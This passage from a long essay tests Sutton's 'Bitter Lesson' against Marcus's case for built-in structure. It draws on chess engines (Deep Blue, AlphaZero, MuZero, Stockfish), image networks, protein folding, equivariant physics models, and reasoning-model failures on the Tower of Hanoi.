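IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions per second on custom chips, which is why Sutton counts it as a victory for search. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen points out, in his notes on "The Bitter Lesson", that Deep Blue also had about 8,000 evaluation features, many of them based on deep knowledge of chess. For example, a rook is usually worth less on a column that its own pawn blocks. But if that pawn can capture an enemy pawn, the column may soon open, so Deep Blue counted the column as about half as valuable to the rook as an unblocked one. This feature was critical in the second game against Kasparov. The team had added many others after studying games that Deep Blue's predecessors lost.

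Nielsen rightly calls Deep Blue a hybrid. He also guesses, admittedly without evidence, that a self-taught program like AlphaZero, if tried in 1997, would have lost badly to it. NeuroChess, a 1995 program that evaluated positions with a neural network, provides some evidence for this. It won only 13% of its games against GNU Chess, an ordinary program of the time, and even its network relied on 175 hand-designed input features.

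Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, so none of this refutes him. Nielsen's better complaint is that when Sutton writes about what works "ultimately", he doesn't say whether he means in five years or a hundred. In chess it took about 20 years, and hand-written evaluation was still standard in the strongest programs until the late 2010s.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Go players find it much harder than chess players do to explain why a position is good. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, no scientist found successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn them. AlphaGo, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, first learned from databases of human games and beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. DeepMind then generalised the method to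 chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and called the result AlphaZero.

AlphaZero has one neural network, which takes a position *s* and produces two outputs: (**p**, *v*) = *f*(*s*). The list **p** gives a probability for each move, and *v* estimates the result of the game. The network guides a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. At each position in the tree, a simulation follows the move *a* with the highest value of

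*Q*(*a*) + *c* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

Here *Q* is the average evaluation of the positions reached through the move so far, *P* is the network's probability for the move, *n* is how often the search has tried it, and *N* is the total number of tries across all moves. With *c* = 1.25 and *N* = 100, a move with *Q* = 0.6 and *P* = 0.7 that the search has tried 80 times scores about 0.71. A move with *Q* = 0.5 and *P* = 0.2 that it has tried only three times scores about 1.13, so the next simulation explores the second move. The bonus for a rarely tried move shrinks as the search tries it more, and at the end the program plays the move it has tried most often.

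The search also supplies the training signal. AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays against itself, running 800 simulations per move. Training adjusts the network to bring **p** closer to the proportion of times the search tried each move, and *v* closer to the final result. Because the search plays better than the network alone, the network learns from stronger play than its own. The improved network in turn makes the search stronger.

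*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned from games against itself. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Its chess training took nine hours and 44 million games. AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish 8, a leading conventional chess program, at one minute per move, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It also beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with 2 draws, and a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

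Stockfish and AlphaZero ran on different hardware, so their match was not a clean comparison of methods. Their search methods are more informative. Stockfish looked at 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero at only 80,000, because AlphaZero's network was slow but much better at picking out promising moves. Cyc had no such guide for its general search through its rules.

### What DeepMind left in

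DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as learning "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Marcus (2018) objected in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, which describes cognition as a function of four things, *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*): innate algorithms, innate representations, innate knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would have no innate representations or knowledge and only a minimal algorithm. AlphaZero's programmers supplied tree search, a network structured to fit the board, and the rules of the game, and Marcus thought DeepMind was unlikely to do as well without them. He called the programs hybrids, close to what he had been advocating.

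Marcus's description is accurate. Silver and colleagues list most of the same items under "domain knowledge" and say that AlphaZero used the rules during its search to work out the position after each move. But there was already some evidence against Marcus's prediction. AlphaGo Zero had exploited the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board gives an equivalent position. Marcus noted that DeepMind left this out for chess, where it would be wrong. DeepMind had also left it out of AlphaZero's version of Go, and that version still beat AlphaGo Zero, although other details of the training had changed too.

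MuZero was a much stronger test. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed the rules from inside the search and replaced them with a learned model, which has three parts:

1. A representation function turns the current board into a list of numbers, the hidden state *s*⁰.
2. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and an imagined move and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward: *r*ᵏ, *s*ᵏ = *g*(*s*ᵏ⁻¹, *a*ᵏ).
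3. A prediction function gives the move probabilities and expected result for each hidden state, as in AlphaZero.

MuZero's hidden state does not have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board, because MuZero is trained only to predict moves, results and rewards. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. In Go, the learned model was good enough that play kept improving as search time increased to 100 times that used in training, just as it did with the real rules.

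MuZero therefore shows that Marcus's prediction was wrong about the rules, though some human input remained. MuZero still got the legal moves in the current position and the winner from the real game, and people designed the format in which it received boards and moves. DeepMind also kept the tree search and the convolutional network.

Marcus had predicted, more specifically, that a system for both Atari and board games would need more innate machinery than either kind of program used alone. An earlier DeepMind program had played Atari games without tree search or built-in rules. MuZero played both Atari and board games, and beat the best previous program in 42 of 57 Atari games. It used the tree search from the board-game programs, as Marcus had expected, but it looked ahead without their built-in rules, so he was wrong that the combined system would need more built in.

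### Chess without search

If the network is good enough, a program might not need to search at all. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, using a transformer, the type of network used in LLMs. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move, estimating the chance of winning after it. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The 270-million-parameter transformer learned to predict these estimates from a line of text describing the position. To play, it scored each legal move once and chose the one with the highest score.

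Ruoss and colleagues' chess model reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data, so the model could not have done this by memorising. Its rating against other programs was only 2299. The researchers suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that people often resign in lost positions while programs play on. The two groups of players may also be hard to compare.

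The transformer sometimes failed to finish won games because, when several moves all looked certain to win, it could switch between plans without completing any of them. To fix this, the researchers had the program play Stockfish's choice whenever the five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish agreed. The "searchless" player therefore relied on search in some winning positions.

They also held a tournament that shows how much search adds to a given network. It included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method.

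| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | 2299 | – |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, as used to label the data | – | 2711 |

For AlphaZero and Leela, the left column shows results for the better of two ways of playing from the network alone, and the right column shows results with 400 simulations per move. Search added 440 points to Leela's rating. A player with that lead should score about 93% against the weaker one.

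Larger transformers played better, but Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether scaling alone would close the gap to Stockfish. Leela's network played better than theirs even without search, which they attribute to chess-specific adaptations. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a report on a newer Leela network, shows that such networks can recognise some long-term features of a position directly. In one example, the network found the only move that reached a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break, and correctly evaluated the position as a draw.

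The experiment suggests that a program can play well without searching during the game. But the transformer's training still depended on search, because Stockfish, which uses search, produced all 15.3 billion of its training labels.

### Stockfish gives up its hand-written evaluation

Stockfish used a traditional evaluation function when AlphaZero beat it. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network of a type invented for shogi programs. A move changes only a few squares, so the program can update the network's first layer instead of recalculating all of it. This makes the network fast enough for a search through many millions of positions per second. The network's early training data came from an older version of Stockfish that used human chess knowledge. Neowin's *Stockfish 16 gets an even higher Elo rating* reports that the developers later used data from Leela as well.

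Stockfish kept its hand-written evaluation as a supplement to the learned one until July 2023, when the developers removed it from the version they were working on. They first tested the change in three matches of 100,000 games each. Removing the hand-written evaluation lowered the program's rating by only about 2 points, according to their notes in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023), so decades of chess knowledge written by hand were adding almost nothing to the learned evaluation. The first official version without it, 16.1, came out in February 2024 and was up to 27 points stronger than version 16, according to the Stockfish release notes.

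Stockfish has nonetheless stayed ahead of Leela, which has the larger network. The 2023 release notes for Stockfish 16 list a win in the season 24 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship and several other titles, with Leela as the challenger in most finals. In 2026, the Stockfish team wrote that version 18 still dominated engine tournaments and could search over 500 million positions per second on the best hardware. Version 19 gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18, but this doesn't show whether the lead over Leela grew.

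The blog post *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* presents Stockfish as a counterexample to Sutton, arguing that its team rejected scaling by putting a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's inside an efficient search. The post is right that a bigger network isn't always the best use of a computer. But Stockfish still relies on a lot of computation, since it searches 500 million positions per second.

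A better objection to Sutton is that Stockfish's search contains knowledge of chess. One rule has the program look further ahead when a move gives check. Another assumes that passing would be worse than making a move, which is true in almost all chess positions but not in every kind of game. Version 18 also brought human-designed features back to the evaluation by giving the network additional inputs about threats. These rules survive because the developers can test each one over tens of thousands of games and drop it when it stops helping, which Cyc's developers could not do with commonsense rules.

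So chess supports Sutton on evaluation, where learned evaluation beat the hand-written kind. It also supports Marcus's claim that the best systems combine networks with programmed search, though Sutton can accept that too. So far, however, the best program's search still uses chess-specific rules, which fits Sutton's argument less well.

### Why games are a favourable case

AlphaZero could play 44 million games of chess because a computer can simulate chess perfectly with little computation. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and every finished game has a clear result. Marcus warned in 2018 that success in such games is weak evidence of ability on problems that lack these features.

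MuZero shows that a program can learn a game's rules, but it needed unlimited access to a game that followed them. Its main Atari version used 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play. It still scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to do many things correctly before earning any points. Schrittwieser and colleagues also built its model on the assumption that a given action always has the same effect, and they did not apply it to games with hidden information, such as poker.

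Search is less useful when the model is inaccurate. MuZero kept getting stronger with longer searches in Go, but in Atari games it stopped improving at about 100 simulations per move, probably because its model of those games was worse. The problem is more serious for a program that plans for the real world, because errors in its model can make a bad plan look good, and it cannot try the plan millions of times to find out. Similar methods are possible in mathematical proof, which is one of the few other subjects with fixed rules and an automatic check on the result.

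## Image recognition and protein folding: structure built into the network

AlphaZero and MuZero learned to play from experience, but DeepMind gave both convolutional networks. The wiring of such a network assumes that a pattern of pieces means much the same thing wherever it appears on the board, though it contains no facts about chess. People choose this kind of assumption, called an inductive bias, and the network still has to learn everything else. Image recognition and protein folding are good fields for measuring how much such a bias helps, because researchers have built strong systems both with and without it.

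### Building in an assumption

A network layer that turns a 224-by-224-pixel greyscale image into another grid of the same size would need about 2.5 billion weights if every output had its own weight for every input. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small neighbourhood, say 3 by 3 pixels, and uses the same nine weights at every position.

Because the weights are shared, if a cat in the picture moves ten dots to the right, the pattern of outputs moves ten dots to the right as well. This property is called equivariance. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, define a network *f* as equivariant to a group of transformations if

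*f*(*g*·*x*) = *g*·*f*(*x*)

for every transformation *g* in the group and every input *x*. The transformations can be shifts, as in convolution, or rotations. Suppose a network predicts the force on each atom in a molecule. If someone rotates the molecule by 90 degrees, the predicted forces should also rotate by 90 degrees and otherwise stay the same. An equivariant network does this exactly, even before training. An ordinary network has to learn it, usually through data augmentation, in which the training program adds randomly rotated copies of the examples.

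### What a bias saves and what it costs

A simple formula describes the trade-off:

error = *b* + *a* · *N*^(−*c*)

Here *N* is the amount of training data, and *c* sets how quickly the error falls as *N* grows. *a* measures how much the network has to learn from data, and *b* is the error that remains however much data it gets. A useful bias lowers *a*, while a wrong one raises *b* because no amount of data can correct an assumption built into the network's wiring.

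Here is an example with invented numbers. Two networks classify photographs, and *c* is ½ for both:

- Structured network: error = 4 + 300/√*N* percent
- Flexible network: error = 2 + 800/√*N* percent

| Training photographs | Structured | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.0% | 10.0% |
| 62,500 | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3% | 2.8% |

The flexible network overtakes the other when 4 + 300/√*N* = 2 + 800/√*N*, so √*N* = 250 and *N* = 62,500. Sutton's argument in effect relies on data and computing power always growing past this point.

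But the crossing exists only because the structured network's assumption is slightly wrong. If it were exactly right, *b* would be 2 for both networks, and the flexible one would always need about seven times as much data to reach the same error, since (800/300)² ≈ 7.1. If the bias also raised *c*, that multiple would grow as the error fell. So whether a bias stops helping depends on its accuracy as well as the amount of data.

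### Convolution against vision transformers

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) made the best-known attempt to apply the transformer, a network developed for language, to images with as few changes as possible. They cut each picture into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and fed the patches to the network like words in a sentence. The transformer's attention operation lets every patch draw information from every other patch, so the network had to learn which patches were neighbours. It kept one feature of convolutional networks, which was to process every patch with the same weights.

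These vision transformers were pre-trained on three collections of labelled pictures, then trained further on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. The table shows the resulting accuracy for two sizes of network.

| Pre-training data | Pictures | Base (86 million parameters) | Large (307 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% |
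| JFT-300M (Google's own) | 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% |

Convolutional networks beat the transformers when trained on the smallest collection, and the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one. The transformers overtook the convolutional networks when trained on the larger collections. Because the three collections differ in more than size, Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of JFT-300M. A small transformer did much worse than a convolutional network requiring similar computation when both were trained on 9 million pictures, but better when they were trained on 90 million. They concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

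Their results also contradict Brooks's claim that a network without convolution would need many orders of magnitude more computation to train, at least when a huge labelled dataset is available. In a controlled comparison on JFT-300M, the transformers needed between a quarter and half as much computation as convolutional networks to reach the same accuracy. However, the transformer didn't have to learn everything convolution provides, because it applied the same weights to every patch. It learned some of the rest from the data. After training, its internal codes for neighbouring positions were similar, as were those for positions in the same row or column, and parts of its early layers used only nearby patches.

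That apparent win for learning over built-in structure became less clear when researchers gave convolution the same resources. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues pre-trained a 2021 convolutional design on about 4 billion images. The transformers in the comparison had used an earlier version of the dataset, with about 3 billion. Training compute is given in thousands of core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips, and the figures for the transformers are estimates.

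| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Pre-training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (NFNet-F7+) | 90.3–90.4% | 110 |
| Transformer (ViT-g/14) | 90.2% | 120 |
| Transformer (SoViT-400m/14) | 90.3% | 130 |
| Transformer (ViT-G/14) | 90.45% | 280 |

So if convolution raises *b* at all, the effect was too small to see at this scale. Part of the transformers' lead in 2020 probably came from comparing them with older convolutional networks. Combining convolution with attention also works, and *CoAtNet* (2021) reports 90.88% for a network that does so.

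Smith and colleagues write that their result "reinforces the bitter lesson", because data and computation mattered more than the choice of architecture. Their interpretation is fair, but the result supports only half of Sutton's argument. He also claimed that built-in structure eventually holds a system back, which did not happen here.

These accuracy figures don't show that a learned symmetry can weaken on new pictures, unlike one that holds by construction. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) reports that more data, larger models and better training increased vision networks' equivariance more than an architectural change designed for that purpose did. However, the networks were less equivariant on test pictures than on training pictures, and the gap grew for pictures unlike the training data.

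### AlphaFold and its simpler successors

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Biologists can read the sequence of the chain cheaply, but measuring the shape takes laborious experiments, so they want to predict one from the other. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made the breakthrough in 2020, with a network whose design reflected a lot of biology and geometry:

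- **Evolutionary input.** The program looks up related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein.
- **A table of pairs.** The network keeps an entry for every pair of amino acids and updates the entries in triangles. What it has worked out about A and C, and about B and C, informs the entry for A and B, because three distances in space have to form a triangle.
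- **Equivariance.** The part that places the atoms gives the same shape whichever way the protein is turned.

None of this says how any particular protein folds. The network learned that from experimentally measured structures.

AlphaFold 3 (2024), which also handles molecules other than proteins, dropped the equivariance. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found no benefit from equivariant designs and instead trained an ordinary network on randomly rotated examples. The developers kept the table of pairs and the triangle updates, in a component called the Pairformer. Most later systems of this kind are built on the Pairformer, according to *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025), which proposes a simpler version that keeps one of the triangle operations.

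Apple's researchers went much further. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, removed the alignments, the table of pairs, the triangles and the equivariance, and used standard transformer blocks. They trained the network by mixing the true atom positions **x** with random noise **ε**:

**x**ₜ = *t* · **x** + (1 − *t*) · **ε**

The network takes the mixture **x**ₜ and the amino acid sequence as input and learns to predict the direction **x** − **ε**, which leads from the noise to the true structure. To fold a new protein, SimpleFold starts from random positions and moves the atoms in many small steps along the predicted directions.

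The next table gives average TM-scores, which measure how well the overall shapes match. A score of 1 is a perfect match. CAMEO22 has 183 test proteins, and the CASP14 set has 70 harder ones. ESMFold, a system from Meta, replaces the alignments with a language model trained on protein sequences but still uses a table of pairs and equivariant geometry.

| System | Alignments? | Built-in geometry? | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
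|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | No | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | No | No | 0.803 | 0.611 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | No | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |

Wang and colleagues call SimpleFold competitive, which is reasonable on CAMEO22. On the harder proteins, however, AlphaFold 2 is far ahead, with an average error in atomic positions of 5.0 ångströms against SimpleFold's 7.7. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom.) The geometry doesn't seem to explain this lead, since ESMFold has similar geometry and scores slightly below SimpleFold. A more likely explanation is the alignments, which are extra data about each protein rather than an assumption built into the network. Alignments are less useful for proteins with few known relatives, and on those, systems based on language models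 tend to do better than AlphaFold 2.

SimpleFold also depends heavily on earlier systems. It gets its description of each sequence from ESM2, the family of protein language models that ESMFold also uses. Simple chemical rules supply a reference shape for each amino acid. Most importantly, the largest SimpleFold model trained on more than 8 million structures predicted by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, and only about 160,000 measured experimentally. The geometry built into those two systems therefore influenced SimpleFold through its training data, much as Stockfish's search influenced the "searchless" chess player through its labels.

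In the formula, AlphaFold 2's biases lowered *a* when measured structures were scarce. Its predictions then helped raise *N* about fiftyfold for the next network, which did not need most of those biases. Training a plain transformer on the measured structures alone would be a better test of whether the built-in geometry was necessary.

### Symmetries that are exactly right

Convolution and triangle updates build in useful guesses about pictures and proteins. The symmetries of physics are a harder case for Sutton because they are exact. A collision unfolds the same way whichever direction the scene faces, so building in that symmetry shouldn't raise *b*, and a network that has it might keep its advantage forever.

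Brehmer and colleagues tested this on simulated scenes in which three to ten solid objects fall and collide. They trained an ordinary transformer and one that was equivariant to shifts, rotations and reflections, then fitted the best test error *L* that each could reach with *C* arithmetic operations of training:

- Ordinary: *L* = 1.03 · *C*^(−0.268)
- Equivariant: *L* = 0.14 · *C*^(−0.236)

From 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, the equivariant network's error was about half that of the ordinary transformer. The exponents describing how each network's error fell with compute were too close to tell apart statistically, so the advantage showed no clear change with scale. The equivariant network's advantage in data efficiency was easier to remove. When both networks trained on a small dataset for thousands of passes, adding randomly transformed copies of the data made the ordinary transformer just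 as data-efficient.

Halving the error would take the ordinary transformer about 13 times as much computation at these exponents (2^(1/0.268) ≈ 13). But the researchers counted theoretical operations. Their equivariant program used the chips less efficiently, and real training times for the same count could differ by as much as a factor of ten, so most of the advantage could disappear in practice until somebody writes faster code. Their largest runs were also about a million times smaller than those used to train the largest language models of the time.

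Chemistry provides a larger test. Chemists simulate molecules by calculating the forces on each atom. Exact quantum calculations are very slow, so chemists train networks to approximate the results. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples. The more fully a network represented rotations, the faster its error fell as computation increased.

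| Network | Exponent | Error left after 10 times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| No built-in rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 72% |
| Equivariant, using simple vectors | 0.173 | 67% |
| Built on distances and angles | 0.255 | 56% |
| Equivariant, using richer geometric objects | 0.403 | 40% |

On these figures, the bias becomes more valuable with scale, the opposite of what Sutton's argument predicts. Neither training on rotated copies of the data nor adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry closed the gap. The four networks differ in other ways, but using richer geometric objects within the last one also improved its exponent, so symmetry probably accounts for part of the effect. The main limitation is model size, since every model had to fit in the memory of a single graphics chip.

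Larger models without built-in rotational symmetry have done better than this trend suggests. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had found plain transformers too unstable to include. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) got a billion-parameter transformer to work on data from the same collection. With equal training computation, it was competitive on some measures with a network designed around physics. Designers of such networks usually pick a cutoff distance beyond which the network ignores other atoms. The transformer had no cutoff, but in its early layers, attention between atoms fell off sharply at around 6 to 12 ångströms, which is about where designers usually set the cutoff.

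Results from 2026 are still mixed. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, found that networks without built-in rotational symmetry can be faster and more accurate when the dataset is large, though they often need more passes through the data. Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, report leading speed and excellent accuracy for equivariant models, which have this symmetry built in, even with extremely large datasets. The value of building in rotational symmetry now seems to depend as much on how the models are engineered as on the principle itself.

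Weather forecasting doesn't settle the dispute either. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) compares Aurora, a transformer, with GraphCast, which passes information along a mesh covering the globe. Aurora gained more from extra data, and GraphCast gained more from extra parameters. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (2026) shows that simple transformers can compete, but leaves the comparison with networks designed for a sphere to later work.

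The most useful guide to when a bias still pays comes from Bigi and colleagues, who estimated how hard each symmetry is to learn. They assumed that forces change noticeably when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångströms, and counted how many transformed copies of an example would cover all the possibilities at that resolution:

- **Mirror images (inversion):** 2 copies.
- **Rotations:** about 20,000. An atom 4 ångströms from the centre can lie anywhere on a sphere of area 4π · 4², and each patch of that sphere has area 0.1².
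- **Shifts:** about a million, for a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide.
- **Reordering the atoms:** 30!, or about 3 × 10³², for an atom with 30 neighbours. The forces must not depend on which neighbour comes first in the list.

A large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations, so a network can learn rotational symmetry without seeing 20,000 rotated copies of each group. Designers can therefore now choose whether to build that symmetry in. They almost always build in symmetry under reordering, because no dataset could contain 10³² reordered copies of each example. Even the ordinary transformer in the collision experiment had this symmetry.

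## Variables and the Tower of Hanoi: do neural networks learn general rules?

When designers build a symmetry into a network, it holds for every input. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus asked whether a network without a built-in rule could learn one from examples that holds for every value, including values that never came up in training. He argued that the networks of the time could not. Researchers still disagree about this, and they often test it with an old puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi.

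### The last digit

In Marcus's example, a network receives a four-digit binary number and has to output the same number. Its training examples are the eight even numbers from 0000 to 1110. A person who sees a few of them guesses that the output equals the input and copies 1111 as 1111, but the network outputs 1110.

To see why, take the simplest version, in which every input digit connects directly to every output digit. With a standard measure of error, each training step changes the weight from input digit *x*ᵢ to output digit *y*ⱼ by

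Δ*w*ⱼᵢ = −*η* · (*y*ⱼ − *t*ⱼ) · *x*ᵢ

where *t*ⱼ is the correct output digit. Every even number ends in 0, so *x*₄ is always 0 and the weights leading from the last input digit never change. The correct last digit *t*₄ is also always 0, so training pushes the last output towards 0 whatever the other digits are. The first three outputs do learn to copy, but they have their own weights, so the fourth gains nothing from this. A hidden layer between input and output doesn't help, because the last output still has its own weights and they only ever learn to produce 0. More even numbers don't help either.

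The whole argument has four steps:

1. People extend some rules to every possible value, however unfamiliar.
2. To do this, a system needs an operation on a variable, such as "whatever *x* is, output *x*".
3. Networks like the one above learn each output separately, so they don't extend a rule to an output that never varied in training.
4. Human minds therefore contain something that these networks lack.

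Marcus cites bees as well as infants to support the first step. Bees can work out the sun's direction in lighting conditions they have never experienced.

"Copy the number" and "copy the first three digits, then write 0" fit the training examples equally well, so one could argue that 1110 isn't a mistake. But people strongly prefer the first rule, so the example is about inductive bias. *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (2019) mentions later work that took up Marcus's problem in this way.

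The third step has held up least well. Marcus wrote in 2022 that he had shown the failure for three-layer forerunners of today's networks, and had concluded only that other systems were not guaranteed to do better. He also accepted that people can wire a network to carry out operations on variables. A convolutional network avoids the problem in his example because it applies the same few weights to every digit, so it learns copying from the first three digits and then copies the fourth as well. Transformers also use the same weights at every position. A transformer could still learn from these examples that numbers end in 0, but its wiring doesn't force it to. The calculation above therefore doesn't apply to LLMs, and only experiments can show how well they generalise.

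The same difficulty can arise with new symbols instead of new positions. In *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021), the task is to recognise whether two letters are identical when the test letters, such as Y and Z, never appeared in training. People find this easy, but a network's success depends on how the letters are encoded and how it is trained. If each letter has its own input, the input for Y is 0 throughout training, like the last binary digit.

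### Learning to be systematic

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2018. In their test, SCAN, a network must translate commands into actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. They used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and were standard before transformers. When Lake and Baroni held back a random selection of commands for testing, the networks got more than 99% of them right. They then changed the training data so that "jump" appeared only on its own, while other verbs appeared in every combination, such as "walk twice" and "run twice". The best network translated about 1% of the combinations with "jump" correctly. A person who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean can work out "jump twice" immediately.

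In 2023, Lake and Baroni published a very different result in *Nature*. They used a standard transformer but changed its training. Each training exercise was a tiny new language, with a few example phrases, their translations into coloured symbols, and further phrases to translate. One made-up word might mean a red circle and another "three times", but both would mean something else in the next language. The network therefore had to work out the meanings from the examples each time instead of memorising them. After training on many such languages, it did about as well as people on a new one, with both just over 80% correct. Similar training brought the error rate on the "jump" test below 1%. The network still failed when the correct output was longer than any in its training.

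Lake and Baroni put no grammar or symbolic machinery into the network, but they wrote the program that generated the languages it was trained on. In each language, a word had a fixed meaning and combined with other words by rules. Brooks would rightly call this human design, because human knowledge about how languages work entered through the training data, much as knowledge of symmetry does when a network is trained on randomly rotated molecules.

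Even so, the result supports LeCun's side on the narrower question of whether symbol use has to be built in. At least for new words, a standard network belongs in Marcus's second group, the systems that lack symbol manipulation but can acquire it from suitable training. However, somebody has to know in advance what kind of generalisation the network needs to practise. LLMs may get some of this practice without special exercises, because ordinary text often introduces a new term and then uses it in new combinations.

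### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are LLMs that developers have trained to write out long working before they answer. The researchers, who were at Apple, worried that models had already seen many published mathematics problems. They chose four puzzles that they could make gradually larger without changing the rules:

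- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- **Checker jumping:** swap red and blue checkers on a line with one empty space.
- **River crossing:** take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
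- **Blocks world:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The researchers mainly compared reasoning models with similar models that don't produce long working. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and compared DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They collected 25 attempts at each puzzle size and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, a solution counted even if it took more moves than necessary.

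On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models, or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but accuracy fell to zero for both on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. As they approached that point, they wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

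The finding that matters most for Marcus's argument is that the models' accuracy collapsed at about the same number of disks even when the prompt spelled out the solution algorithm. The rule for moving eight disks is the same as for moving three, so a system that could apply it reliably should have managed both.

### How much of the collapse was length?

The first objection is that the solution gets long very quickly, because moving *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The table assumes that a model needs 10 tokens to write each move and has a 1% chance of getting each move wrong.

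| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically 0 |

On this assumption, the list of moves alone exceeds 64,000 tokens at 13 disks, so failures at that size are not evidence about reasoning. The revised version of the paper leaves out everything above 12 disks. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the collapse came far below the limit. With eight disks the first mistake came at around move 40, and with ten disks usually within about the first 100 moves.

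A more serious problem is that a sudden collapse doesn't have to mean the model's reasoning broke down at a certain size. In the last column of the table, accuracy drops from 73% to 8% although each move is just as reliable as before. Shojaee and colleagues tested a version of this objection by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token, which removes the randomness from its answers. It still collapsed at eight disks, whereas with the randomness it solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. The test is a weak reply, because a model that always chooses its most likely token can still get one move in a hundred wrong.

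A better reply is that, judging from their data, mistakes seem to have become more frequent as the puzzle grew. If Claude's first mistake comes at around move 40, its error rate can be roughly estimated as one move in 40. At that rate it would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, less than half the time (0.975³¹ ≈ 46%), but Claude solved it almost every time.

Another objection, made in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), was that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat that holds three people is too small for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues now report only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They answer that the models mostly failed from three pairs on, and the three-pair puzzle takes just 11 moves to solve. Claude could write about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but made a mistake by about the fifth move of the river crossing.

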